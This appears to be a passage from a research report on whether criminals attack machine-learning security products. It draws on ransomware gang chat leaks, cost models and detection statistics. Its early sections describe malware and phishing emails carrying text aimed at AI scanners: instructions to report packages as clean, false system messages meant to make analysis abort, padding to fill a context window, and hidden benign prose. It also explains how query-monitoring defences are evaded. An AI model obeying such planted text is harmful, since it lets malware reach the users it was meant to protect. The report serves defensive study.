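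In the blocked cases, the researchers could see the models begin to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail removed the answer, so the models had not mistaken the malware for a harmless file. The malware then gets through if the scanner's developers have it treat a missing answer as "nothing found". If the scanner instead sends the package to an analyst or runs it in an isolated environment, the attacker has only drawn attention to the malware.

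This is the strongest public evidence that such text can work, since the text came from real malware and stopped models that people use. But Cohen tested general-purpose models, not a security product with other layers of detection, and notes that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. The package also had several suspicious features that a scanner could catch without a model. For example, it ran a script on installation, though it supposedly contained only type definitions.

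SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, describes a related variant called Hades. The security company Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The malware stole access keys and other credentials from developers' computers, following the same pattern as earlier malware by a group called TeamPCP. According to an account of the code quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), Hades also put forbidden subject matter and invented system instructions in a long comment before the malicious code.

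WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) quotes Socket as saying that the text was "not a magical bypass against static detection". According to Socket, pattern matching and rules about behaviour still worked, and the trick was practical only against naive systems that rely on a language model first. Attackers would have little reason to use a computed attack on such a system, since a few sentences might be enough.

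The attackers used more than one method. ESET's *GuardBreaker* cites a report by another company, StepSecurity, that a prompt in the Hades campaign told any model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. *GuardBreaker* also describes an npm package whose main file repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malicious script.

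ESET's own case comes from the war in Ukraine. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in the comments of a script that installed its malware. Markovic (2026) reported the case on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. ESET infers that the group was allowing for an AI system in the target's defences. This is reasonable, because the group had also written malware that checked for two programs analysts use. But the group may not have known whether the target had such a system, since adding a comment just in case takes almost no effort.

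Guardrails interfere with legitimate security work. In September 2026 Cisco Talos called this a "safety penalty" and a growing problem for defenders. The attackers therefore had good reason to think a model might refuse to read their malware.

### A more elaborate attempt

Gaslight, a backdoor for Mac computers, took more effort than the other examples. It steals browser data, the user's stored passwords and other files, and lets its operator run commands. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) found 38 false system messages inside it about problems such as expired access, exhausted memory and a full disk. They were apparently meant to make an AI tool abandon or shorten its analysis.

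The author also surrounded the messages with markings like those an analysis tool might put around its data. This suggests that the author knew something about how such tools prepare their prompts, or at least guessed carefully. The technique is still much simpler than training a proxy model, but more sophisticated than Skynet's single instruction.

Someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and a month later none of the static engines there detected it. The messages probably don't explain this, because static engines would not act on them. SentinelLABS examined the file but did not report testing the messages on a model. It attributed Gaslight with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity.

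OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) makes a stronger claim than SentinelLABS, which had described what the messages were built to do. It is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, and its summary is labelled as AI-generated. It says that the malware manipulates AI tools into misinterpreting or aborting their analysis, "enabling data theft and system compromise". A researcher who used the entry to count successful attacks would include one that nobody had observed.

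### Phishing emails

Phishers began trying prompt injection at about the same time as malware authors. In August 2025 a researcher named Anurag found hidden text in an email warning Gmail users that their passwords would expire. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* says the text was designed to confuse automated analysis. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, more cautiously calls the techniques "possible" prompt injection.

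An email from 6 September is clearer evidence. It claimed to carry an invoice from Booking.com, and SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the email's hidden text instructed a language model to classify it as benign. The sender also hid irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that detect an email's language.

Scholten and Filar (2026), who work for the email-security company Sublime, report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections they saw in the wild were attempts to get a benign verdict from AI security tools. Their statement is about the purpose of the prompt injections Sublime finds, not how many phishing emails contain one.

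Sublime Security also uses the term "prompt injection" broadly. In one of its examples, from May 2026, the phisher had copied a genuine newsletter into the hidden part of the email. The newsletter contained no instructions for the model. Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection because the harmless text may lead an AI system to judge the email benign, but the technique is closer to the hidden prose that spammers have long used against statistical filters.

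Sublime says the newsletter trick could change the verdict if the hidden text is rich enough and the other signs of phishing are weak. Sublime's own product flagged the email because of its urgent language, suspicious links, first-time sender and other features. Luke Wescott, an engineer at the company, told IT Brew that phishers were trying to find out what they could get away with. If he is right, they may keep or drop the method depending on what they learn.

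Counting emails that contain invisible characters can overstate the number of prompt injections. Microsoft (2026) searched email for such characters, which can carry hidden instructions to a language model. Matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026, but the messages behind the increase were finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past ordinary filters. The search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters.

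### Does the text help the attacker?

Fetterman gives the only success rate that covers several malware families. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time, though Fetterman calls the overall effect inconsistent. That rate is much better than Skynet's result, but it measures the effect on an AI analysis, not the share of malware that got past a complete product.

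The text has a cost for the attacker as well, because a scanner can search for it. Let a be the probability that a product's language model misses a malicious file without the text, a′ the probability that it misses the file with the text, and t the probability that a search for such text catches it. If the search is independent of the model and the other layers work equally well in both cases, adding the text helps the attacker only when

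a′ × (1 − t) > a.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text raises the model's chance of missing the file from 10% to 40%. The attacker gains if the search catches the text less than 75% of the time. He quadruples his chance of getting past the model if the product never searches for the text, but adding it may hurt his chances against a product like Koi's, which looks for this kind of manipulation.

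Fetterman goes further, arguing that the text must always be in plain language and is therefore always detectable. This is convincing for a direct order to ignore previous instructions, but less so for a comment that describes a malicious script as a mathematics exercise, since honest programmers also explain their code in comments. A hidden newsletter is even harder to recognise from its wording, because a legitimate sender wrote it.

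### Do these cases change the older finding?

In the reports on malware padding and encryption, vendors had to infer that criminals were thinking about a model, and there was usually another explanation. The false Booking.com invoice and the Hades packages leave little doubt that criminals were trying to influence one. It is no longer accurate to say that criminals hardly ever target the model, at least where the model can read English and targeting it takes only a few sentences.

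The older finding still holds for computed attacks, because none of the reports describes a criminal training a proxy model or using an optimiser to choose the text. None of them shows that a criminal's text caused a security product to let through an attack on a customer either, so even the clearest cases don't meet all four tests.

The number of cases is a poor guide to how common this method is compared with other attacks on detectors. Defenders probably notice a larger share of these attempts and publish more of those they notice, because text addressed to an AI model is easy to recognise and a request for a nuclear weapon inside a computer worm attracts press coverage. Some companies also search specifically for such text. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a toolkit for finding and tracking malware that involves AI, which Talos used to collect 84 samples from four families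 between January 2025 and July 2026. Nobody can run a comparable search for files that criminals padded to evade a particular learned detector.

A sample in a public collection may also never have reached a victim. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, and only 12 of them appeared on computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware using an AI company's name. The study also included malware written with AI and programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in their names, so it is not a count of prompt injections. Its data from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Skynet appeared on VirusTotal, so they can't show how many of the later attempts reached anyone.

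## Do criminals have cheaper ways past these products?

No published case shows a criminal using a computed attack on a security product. The usual explanation is that criminals have cheaper ways past the product. Leaked chats from two ransomware gangs, and court and police records, show what some criminals pay for instead.

### The argument from cost

Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a July 2022 Twitter discussion in which Battista Biggio, who researches attacks on machine learning, suggested that an automated search over changes to a program could find blind spots even in a complicated product. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, replied that cybercrime is a business and that optimising the sample "is not the expensive part". He thought the expensive part was building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious mark in common.

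A criminal who infects computers in bulk can't rely on one file, because a vendor that catches it once can block it everywhere. He needs a steady supply of working files that don't resemble one another. Any shared trait lets the vendor write a single pattern that detects the whole series, as the fixed layout of Cerber's archives did. An optimiser that lowers a model's score doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse if it keeps putting similar material in the same places.

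This gives criminals little reason to use computed attacks. A criminal who has built such a tool can probably already get files past products, so an optimiser adds little. A criminal without one won't get much use out of an optimiser either, because the vendor will soon recognise his files. Berlin bet that if someone deployed most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and force the attacker to rewrite his generator. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when a large number of more common attacks already get past detection.

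Biggio answered that the changes researchers make to programs are legitimate, and that he and his colleagues had never set out to beat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think he and Berlin had different attackers in mind. Berlin was talking about attacks at scale, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker. The difference matters for ransomware, because a gang that sends a file to one rich company may need it to work for only a few hours. Berlin also worked for a vendor and gave no measurements to support his prediction.

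Some experimental evidence suggests that computed attacks become less effective over time. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested models that detect attacks in network traffic. Regularly retraining these models on recent data made gradient-based attacks less effective, even though the new data contained no such attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy also point out that outsiders can't practise on a network detector because they can't see its output. This is much less of an obstacle with antivirus software, which a criminal can buy.

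### Getting in without malware

Intruders can avoid a detector that judges files by using stolen logins instead of sending a file. Ransomware gangs often buy access to a company from brokers who search large collections of stolen logins, according to Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder*. The brokers get these logins from criminals who run password-stealing malware, and many of the logins work on the remote-access systems that employees use outside the office.

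Black Basta, a ransomware gang said to have extorted more than $100 million, also looked for passwords itself. In May 2024 one member told the leader about a search service that returned "tons of passwords" when he entered an organisation's domain. The exchange is among about 200,000 of the gang's messages, mostly in Russian, that someone leaked in February 2025. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) translates and analyses many of them.

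Sometimes an employee lets the intruder in. Trend Micro describes a case in which attackers flooded an employee's inbox with email and then called, posing as IT support. They persuaded the employee to give them control of the computer through a help tool that comes with Windows. A file detector should allow this tool, because the program is genuine.

These methods avoid only some of the defences. A product may use learned models to judge logins or the behaviour of programs, and the gang must eventually run something that encrypts the victim's files. Black Basta avoided the product at that stage too. In April 2024 its leader complained that computers protected by Falcon, CrowdStrike's EDR product, restarted when the gang ran its ransomware. He said that on such networks the gang now encrypted only the servers that host virtual machines. EDR software often doesn't run on those servers. This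 is direct evidence for the economic explanation, because the leader describes choosing a different target after a product interfered with the gang's ransomware.

### Repackaging and private scanners

When criminals do need to run a file, they can pay for crypting, a service that disguises the file with a tool called a crypter. IBM's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborate in new factions* reports finding the same crypters on many kinds of malware used by gangs that grew out of Conti, once the most profitable ransomware group. IBM linked much of this malware to attacks by Black Basta and others, and also found the crypters on the ransomware itself. Sharing a crypter spreads the cost of the engineering that Berlin described.

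In October 2023 Black Basta's leader posted what reads like a seller's advertisement for a program that installs malware. The seller admits that some products detect the file before it runs, but says that "any crypt" should remove those detections. The seller evidently regarded static detection, where many machine-learning malware models are used, as a routine problem with a standard fix.

The criminal still has to find out whether the disguise works. VirusTotal is a risky place to check because it shares uploaded files with antivirus vendors. Black Basta's members used it anyway, and one reported in October 2023 that a script was clean on every engine. Private scanning services offer a similar test without sharing the files. One of them, Scan4you, let customers upload files anonymously and promised not to pass information about the files to antivirus companies, according to the U.S. Department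 of Justice. Security Affairs' *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* dates the service to 2009, and Dark Reading's *'Scan4you' Operator Gets 14-Year Sentence* (2018) reports that at least 30,000 people used it to test malware.

The trade continued after the long prison sentence. On 27 May 2025, authorities in several countries seized AVCheck. Dutch police, quoted by Tech Monitor, described it as one of the largest services of this kind in the world. Investigators found links between its administrators and two crypting services. A customer could therefore have a file disguised, test it, and have it disguised again if a product still detected it.

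The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says investigators made undercover purchases and confirmed that the services were designed for crime. They also connected email addresses and other data to known ransomware groups. SecurityWeek adds that investigators seized AVCheck's database, which could eventually show how many times a typical customer tested a file before it passed. The official accounts don't give that number or a price. But Scan4you had 30,000 users, so it can't have been affordable only to rich gangs.

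### The gangs' own laboratories

Large gangs also buy the products and test their malware on them directly. Conti set aside several thousand dollars a month for security and antivirus tools, according to Krebs on Security (2022), which examined almost two years of the gang's leaked chats. Not all of the money was for testing malware, since one manager ordered a subordinate to install EDR software on every administrator's computer to protect Conti's own secrets. But an image in BushidoToken's *Lessons from the Conti Leaks* (2022) shows members testing malware against ESET's antivirus and Windows Defender, and altering it until neither product detected it.

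Conti had trouble buying Carbon Black, another EDR product, so it paid a third party to buy it. Varonis' *ContiLeaks* gives the price as €14,800 plus 20% in fees, with about $30,000 more for the intermediary, which was more than the product itself cost.

Conti had less success with Sophos. In *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers*, Jones, who writes for Sophos, says that Conti's members took out a free trial and then, on 27 May 2020, tried to buy the full product in the name of an invented company in Kyiv. They abandoned the purchase after Sophos and its local sales partner asked for a video call first. Jones says the gang's logs confirm the failed attempts and show that it wanted more access because Sophos's products were blocking some of its malware. Blocking criminals' files evidently gives them a reason to do more testing. Sophos lets suspicious people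 take free trials partly because it learns from what they test.

By April 2024 Black Basta had five security products, including Falcon and SentinelOne, and planned to buy two more. The member who ran the gang's laboratory admitted that reproducing a real company's network would be difficult, but said it was even harder to be "a blind kitten". Yoshikawa and colleagues conclude that the gang was trying to copy its targets' conditions as closely as it could.

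The leader's complaint about Falcon helps explain why. He called it the worst product because it let the gang work, even with the most obvious files, while recording what they did, and then removed everything at once. An optimiser that made the first file look harmless would have helped little, because the gang's trouble began after the file was running.

The two leaks are not fully independent evidence. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* identifies Black Basta's leader as Tramp, a former senior figure in Conti, and describes the gang as a rebrand of Conti. The chats therefore show the habits of one wealthy circle of ransomware criminals over several years. Phishers and sellers of password stealers may work quite differently.

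### Switching the product off

An intruder who has gained enough control of a computer can try to disable its security software. Kroll's *Black Basta* (2023) lists disabling antivirus and EDR tools among the gang's objectives. The program advertised in Black Basta's chat in October 2023 was also supposed to make Windows Defender ignore the malware it installed. If this works, it removes the learned model and several other layers at once, whereas a computed attack defeats only the model.

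Other ways past these products are not always easy, however. In November 2023 a member of Black Basta wrote that an older method no longer let the gang run a well-known password-extraction tool on computers with EDR, because vendors had "tightened the screws". He thought the only remaining option was to write a driver, a low-level component of Windows, and get it certified. That could take as much skill as building an optimiser. The economic explanation can still hold if some alternatives are hard, but it requires at least one easy method to keep working as vendors improve their products.

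### When would a computed attack pay?

A criminal should compare what a computed attack adds to his expected income with what it adds to his costs. Let p₀ be the chance that an attack on a victim succeeds with the cheaper method, p₁ the chance with a computed attack, V the value of the victim and ΔC the extra cost. For a single victim, the computed attack pays only if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > ΔC.

If the criminal can use the same tool on n similar victims before vendors learn to block it, the left side is multiplied by n.

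The leaked chats give an idea of what gangs pay for their tools:

| Purchase | Gang | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security products, for testing and self-protection | Conti | Several thousand dollars a month | Krebs on Security |
| Carbon Black, through an intermediary | Conti | €14,800 plus 20% in fees, and about $30,000 for the intermediary | Varonis |
| Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing network security that criminals misuse | Conti | $60,000, half of it for the company that bought it for them | Krebs on Security |
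| Rental of IcedID, which installs other malware | Black Basta | About $4,000 a month | Trellix |
| A tool for secretly controlling a computer | Black Basta | 15,000, apparently in dollars | Trellix |
| A year's exclusive use of DarkGate, which also installs malware | Black Basta | $1 million (asking price) | Trellix |

Krebs on Security quotes messages about the value of victims, in which a negotiator who was friendly with Conti wrote that one company would pay at most $1 million and another at most $200,000.

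No source gives the price of a computed attack. The closest published measure of effort is the apparently automated entry in the 2021 phishing contest. Apruzzese and colleagues report that its submissions ran from day 17 to day 42. The assumed extra cost to a gang of building a reliable tool of this kind for malware is $60,000. This figure is a guess, but Conti spent that much to obtain a single tool, Cobalt Strike. The figure excludes a test laboratory, which the gang would need for either method.

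With these figures, a computed attack on one victim worth $200,000 must raise the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points to cover its extra cost. For a victim worth $1 million, 6 points would be enough. Krebs on Security cites an estimate that Conti took at least $180 million in 2021, so the gang could easily have afforded the experiment. The extra cost alone therefore can't explain why a gang like this would not try, and the reason has to be that a computed attack would add very little to its chances.

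Retesting makes this plausible. Suppose each repackaged version of a file has a chance q of getting past a product, independently of the others. If the gang tries k versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If we assume q is 20%, a gang that tries ten versions has an 89% chance of getting at least one past the detector. A computed attack that always worked would add only about 11 points. The gang also has to get through the other defences, take over the network and persuade the victim to pay. If we assume it does all this 20% of the time, the computed attack raises its overall chance of being paid by about 2 points, which is worth roughly $4,300 per victim when the ransom is $200,000. The gang would have to attack 14 such victims, or three with ransoms of $1 million each, to recover the $60,000.

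Berlin's bet depends on n, the number of victims. If Sophos and other vendors could block the tool's output within hours, a gang might not reach 14 victims. If the gang used the tool sparingly on its richest targets, it might need only three. Criminals therefore have a good reason to prefer ordinary methods, but a patient gang with valuable victims might still use a computed attack.

Phishers have less reason to invest in attacking the detectors. Each victim is usually worth far less, and phishers have little time to recover an investment. Allagan and colleagues cite research finding that 95% of phishing campaigns end within 72 hours. Their simulation also suggests that cheap changes are often enough to evade detection.

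### Beating a model without knowing it

The economic explanation does not imply that learned detectors resist evasion well. If criminals test many versions of a file and keep one that passes, they are already searching for inputs that the product's model misclassifies.

One exchange among Black Basta's members shows how quickly this can happen. On 22 May 2024, one member reported that CrowdStrike's product had detected a file. Forty-one minutes later, a colleague replied that he was remaking it. Less than two and a half hours after the first message, the first member said that one of the copies was fine, at least when started in a particular way. The colleague kept working because he wanted a completely clean version.

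Nobody in the exchange asked which component had caught the file. If it was a learned model, the gang needed only one morning to find an input that the model got wrong, without calculating anything and possibly without knowing that the model existed. In the exchanges on evasion that Yoshikawa and colleagues quote, members name products but never discuss machine learning. This is product-tested evasion, and it may be the most common way criminals defeat learned detectors.

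The gang's search is less efficient than an optimiser's because the gang sees only whether the product detects each version and has no score to guide the next attempt. But that matters little if someone can make another version in a few minutes.

Each test could also help the vendor block the next version of the malware. The member who ran Black Basta's laboratory warned that the security product sent samples straight to VirusTotal, and thought the vendor probably ran them in its own laboratory too. An attack that needs thousands of queries to the real product would reveal far more than ten quick attempts. A gang could avoid this by practising on a proxy model, though the result would be less reliable.

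### Why fraudsters do attack face checks

Fraudsters have beaten face checks that use machine learning, so criminals don't avoid machine learning as such. The decision rule suggests why they attack these checks. A fraudster who has to pass a face check before he can open an account or claim a payment can't get around it just by stealing a password, so p₀ is low. Once he has passed, he may have little left to do before he gets the money. A malware author who fools a file detector still has to carry out the rest of the intrusion.

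Raff and colleagues similarly consider a model that a company uses only internally a less likely target than a fraud model used on customers, some of whom may be criminals. They also point out that a criminal who gets a loan by deceiving a model may send the money to a country that won't return it. The lender can often recover money from an ordinary borrower whom the model approved by mistake, so the criminal's loan may cost it many times more.

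The rule also predicts that fraudsters will use the cheapest attack that works. This fits the recorded cases, none of which is known to have involved an optimiser. However, a successful attack on a face check is more likely to be discovered than one on a malware detector. This, rather than the criminals' incentives, could explain some of the difference between the two records.

### What AI agents change

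Berlin made his argument in 2022, when building a tool that could produce many different working files required skilled programmers. By late 2026 AI agents can do much of this work, so the part he called expensive is becoming cheaper. Black Basta had begun using AI this way by 2024. According to Trellix, when security products detected some of the gang's malware, the leader told a programmer to have ChatGPT rewrite the tools in another programming language. The gang used AI to speed up the ordinary method and did not need to study the detector.

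Cheaper engineering could make computed attacks more attractive. If agents cut the extra cost in the earlier example from $60,000 to $6,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, the gang would recover that cost after two victims worth $200,000 each, instead of 14.

But agents also make repackaging cheaper. If the gang can now try 30 versions of a file instead of ten, the chance that at least one passes rises from 89% to 99.9%. A computed attack then adds almost nothing to that chance, so the gang would need more than 120 victims to recover even $6,000. Vendors can also use agents to recognise a new series of files sooner, which reduces how many victims a tool can reach.

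The second result depends heavily on the assumption that each version has an independent chance of passing. If a model detects something that repackaging never changes, further versions will fail for the same reason. Suppose ordinary methods get past a product in at most 70% of cases, however many versions the gang tries. A computed attack that always passed would then be worth $12,000 per victim and would pay for itself on the first victim. A vendor could check which assumption is closer to the truth by repackaging a large set of known malicious programs many times each and counting the programs for which every version fails.

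Agents may also make the two methods harder to tell apart. A gang could tell an agent to keep altering a file until a product no longer flagged it. The agent might try random changes, work out which features the model used, or write an optimiser. The gang would have no reason to ask which it had done, and the answer might not be clear from the finished file.

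## Would a successful attack on a detector be noticed?

A successful computed attack triggers no alert. Suppose a criminal emails a password-stealing program to someone at a company, and the product's model gives it a score of 0.6. The blocking threshold is 0.8, so the product delivers the file. It may record the score, along with the scores of all the harmless files that arrived that day. The vendor learns of the mistake only if something else draws attention to the file, and even then it usually learns that the model missed a sample but not why.

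Another layer may catch the program within minutes, for instance when EDR software stops it as it starts reading the browser's stored passwords. The vendor then has the file, its low score and a record of its behaviour. These prove that the model was wrong but not that someone evaded it, because a new program that nobody has disguised can also score 0.6. To prove evasion, the vendor would need an earlier version that did the same thing and that the model caught.

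If no layer stops the program, the customer may discover the theft weeks later and call in investigators, who want to know how the intruder got in, what he took and whether he still has access. They may find the program and send it to the vendor. But if they also find a stolen login or a disabled security product, they can explain the intrusion without checking how the model scored the program.

The vendor may also find the file itself by running an updated product over files it has stored, but this can take a long time. Huang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, identified 13,855 files that malware developers had apparently submitted to VirusTotal for testing. On first submission, 64% of them were not flagged by any antivirus engine. The researchers confirmed that a sample of these undetected files was malicious and rescanned 198 of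 them over several weeks from December 2015. Only two of the 198 had since been flagged by any engine.

Other missed files have gone unnoticed for years. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues searched the records of Anubis, a public sandbox (a service that runs submitted files and reports what they do), for files from twelve well-known campaigns of targeted attacks, including Stuxnet and Regin. In every case, someone had submitted at least one file between one month and 44 months before the campaign became public, and nobody had paid attention to it.

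A rescan finds only what the vendor has since learned to recognise, and a computed attack that turns up this way looks like any other old miss. Evidence that the criminal was aiming at the model has to come from his preparations, such as a log of the versions he tried, or an optimiser or proxy model on his computer. (Text addressed to a language model is the exception, because anyone who opens the file can read it.)

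### Why a vendor often cannot tell

Malware changes constantly, so a model trained on last year's samples is worse at recognising this year's. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that this decline, called concept drift, can happen without any attacker intending it. A vendor whose model starts missing more files will suspect that it needs newer training data. Retraining with the missed files added will often fix the problem whether or not someone attacked the model, so the vendor has little reason to pay an analyst to investigate the cause.

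The number of ordinary misses also makes computed attacks hard to find. Suppose a product examines ten million malicious files in a month and its model catches 99% of them, missing 100,000. If 50 of those are computed attacks, they make up one miss in 2,000. An analyst who could always recognise a computed attack would still have to examine about 6,000 randomly chosen misses for a 95% chance of finding one.

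The Gmail study shows that a successful attack can look like an ordinary error. If a criminal had sent the altered PDF, the trace in Gmail's systems would have been a file that the router assigned to the wrong type and then a scan that found nothing. Routers also fail on unaltered files. According to Google figures cited by Nasr and colleagues, 3% of files remained unidentified even after Magika improved the process. The researchers also had little need to practise on Gmail, beyond sending several samples through it to check that it behaved like the public version of Magika.

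Even people who know how a file was made may be unable to tell why a model misclassified it. When Nasr and colleagues tested their hardened version of Magika, it still misclassified some files in which they had changed many bytes. They write that this might be ordinary classification error rather than a sign that an attack developed on their proxy models had transferred. They had made the changes themselves and had access to both sets of models, whereas a vendor that receives one missed file from a customer has much less information.

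Their results do suggest a test for vendors. Changes calculated to fool one model often failed on a retrained copy, so a vendor could run the malicious files it missed through several retrained copies of its own model. A file that gets past the product's model but few of the copies would deserve a closer look, whereas one that gets past them all probably falls into a blind spot they share. The test would also flag some ordinary borderline files, and it would miss an attacker who had practised on several copies at once. No vendor appears to have published results from such a test.

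### Watching for practice runs

An attacker who practises on the real product has to send it many versions of a file, and the vendor can look for these even if it can't recognise the finished attack. Eykholt and colleagues tested this idea on an image classifier. They ran two standard computed attacks against it. One had full knowledge of the model, and the other could only submit images and read the scores. Both attacks refine an image in small steps, so successive queries are similar. They added three simple monitors, each of which compared new queries with the last 50 and raised an alert if two were too similar.

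The monitors caught between 51% and 94% of the attacks, depending on the monitor, the attack and how the classifier had been trained. In a separate check for false alarms, one monitor found no suspicious matches among about 132,000 ordinary images and voice recordings. But attackers almost always succeeded if they sent enough ordinary images between their attack images to push earlier attempts out of the monitor's memory. They could also send only ordinary queries and use the answers to train a proxy model.

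Similarity is a weaker clue for malware. An attacker can't change a program's features slightly, since a program either requests a certain function from the operating system or doesn't. Instead, he adds features taken from harmless programs. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that monitors designed for other kinds of data did much worse at catching such attacks. Their own system measures, among other things, how far apart recent queries are, how many features they share and how unusual each one is. A second model uses these measurements to decide whether an attack is in progress. The system pools the queries of all users, because an attacker may spread his attempts over many accounts. In tests on Android and Windows malware, it cut the success rate of query attacks by more than 80%.

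In both studies the researchers launched the attacks themselves, so the results show that a vendor could detect probing, but not how much probing occurs. Apruzzese and colleagues give no count of probing attempts at Facebook, and no vendor appears to have published one for a security product. Even the organisers of the 2021 phishing evasion contest logged only the contestants' submissions, not their individual queries.

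The best evidence from live traffic comes from public scanning services. Huang and colleagues collected records of 153 million submissions to VirusTotal over 102 days, from October 2015 to January 2016, and searched them for people developing Android malware. They first looked for clues that did not require opening the files, such as files that were new to VirusTotal, had names containing words like "test" or "debug", or attracted fewer detections with each version. They then downloaded the suspicious files and compared their code, signing certificates and build times. A file built less than a day before its submission was probably submitted by its author, since a victim would rarely have received it so soon.

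The researchers identified 1,623 submitters in 83 countries. In 99 series of similar files, a later version drew fewer detections than an earlier one, and in 45 of these, detections fell to zero. Twenty-six of the 45 series took about 20 to 30 minutes, so the researchers suspected that the developers had good tools for altering their files.

This is strong evidence that samples were tested against security products to evade detection, but the records show only each engine's verdict, not which component produced it or who submitted the sample. The cluster that most resembled a systematic attack on detectors consisted of batches of evolving samples spread over 13 accounts in Singapore. It was not a crime, because the submitter, one of the most active, was a security researcher who later published the findings at a conference.

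Graziano and colleagues did something similar with Anubis. They grouped programs that were more than 70% alike and arrived within a week of each other, then trained a classifier to pick out the groups that looked like work in progress. It flagged 3,038 groups over six years, and they estimated that a working system would produce two or three alerts a day, few enough for a person to check.

In one of their examples, somebody submitted three versions of a Trojan within 15 minutes. The second version added a timing check that made the program quit if it was running in the sandbox, and the third changed only the check's threshold. An analyst with only the last file could have seen that the Trojan avoided sandboxes, but would have needed the series to see that its author was adjusting it to this particular one. A vendor would need a similar series, with its model's score for each version, to show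 that a criminal was working against the model.

The researcher Brandon Dixon also used VirusTotal submission records to watch two groups, believed to be based in China and Iran, adjust their code for weeks while fewer and fewer scanners detected it, according to Security Affairs' *Analyze VirusTotal Metadata to profile hackers*. He could sometimes predict when they would attack. More recently, Check Point found a group of VirusTotal accounts working together to have malicious files classed as safe, The Hacker News reports.

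Careful criminals avoid leaving such records by using private scanners. IT Security Guru's *75% of Malware Uploaded on “No-Distribute” Scanners Is Unknown to Researchers* (2018) reports that three-quarters of the samples on those scanners never reach public ones like VirusTotal. Graziano and colleagues also had to leave out packed programs, because they could not have checked the results by reading the code. Packing is a common disguise, so they probably excluded much of the testing that criminals do.

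### How a thousand attacks could leave one or two cases

The earlier formula for MITRE's catalogue treated noticing an attack as one step. For attacks on a model it is really two, because a vendor can notice the malware without recognising what the attacker did to it. Let A be the number of successful computed attacks, d the share in which the vendor discovers the missed file, r the share of those that it recognises as aimed at the model, and p the share of recognised attacks that it makes public. The expected number of public cases is

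E = A × d × r × p.

If each attack comes to light independently of the others, the chance that there is no public case at all is about e^(−E). All the inputs in this table are invented:

| Attacks (A) | Discovered (d) | Recognised (r) | Published (p) | Expected public cases (E) | Chance of no public case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 30% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 30% | 0.15 | 86% |
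| 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 15 | Less than one in a million |

In the first row, vendors discover 100 of the thousand files, recognise five as attacks on a model, and publish one or two. Even so, finding no published cases would not be surprising. That result is about four times as likely with 100 attacks as with 1,000, so it is only modest evidence for the smaller number.

The third row differs from the first only in how often vendors recognise the attacks, but an empty record would be almost impossible in the third row. The likelihood of an empty record therefore depends heavily on the recognition rate, which nobody has measured. A vendor could measure it by having an employee add a few computed attacks to the missed files that its analysts review, then counting how many the analysts identify.

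Real attacks would not be independent. If one gang made all thousand attacks with the same tool, a single arrest could expose them all, and without that arrest they might all stay hidden. For the same expected number of cases, the chance of having none on record is therefore higher than the table shows.

### What a sample of misses can rule out

Someone who suspects that computed attacks are rare can approach the question from the other side, by examining missed samples and finding none. Suppose a share f of all missed samples are computed attacks. The chance that n randomly chosen ones include none is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

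f = 3/n.

If an analyst examines 300 random misses and finds no computed attack, we can be 95% confident that such attacks make up less than about 1% of all misses. With 3,000 misses, the limit falls to 0.1%.

The Norton phishing study is the nearest thing to such a sample. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 4,600 uncertain pages and could not trace any of the 100 suspicious ones to a computed attack. Taken at face value, this result puts the share of computed attacks among evasive-looking pages below 3%. If their quick look at the other 4,500 was also reliable, computed attacks made up at most 3/4,600, or about 0.07%, of all uncertain pages, which is about six of the 9,174 that month.

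Both figures are valid only if the reviewers would have recognised a computed change, which is doubtful. If a reviewer recognises such a change with probability s, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). With an illustrative s of 10%, the limit rises to about 0.7% for the 4,600 pages and to 30% for the 100.

A more serious problem is that the pages were not a random sample of misses, because Norton's detector had given all of them uncertain scores. A good computed attack would get a score that clearly indicated a legitimate page. In the 2021 contest, for example, a page counted as evasive only if the detector put the probability of phishing below 10%. A page that scored this low on Norton's detector would probably have been let through and left out of the sample, so the limit applies only to attacks that got uncertain scores.

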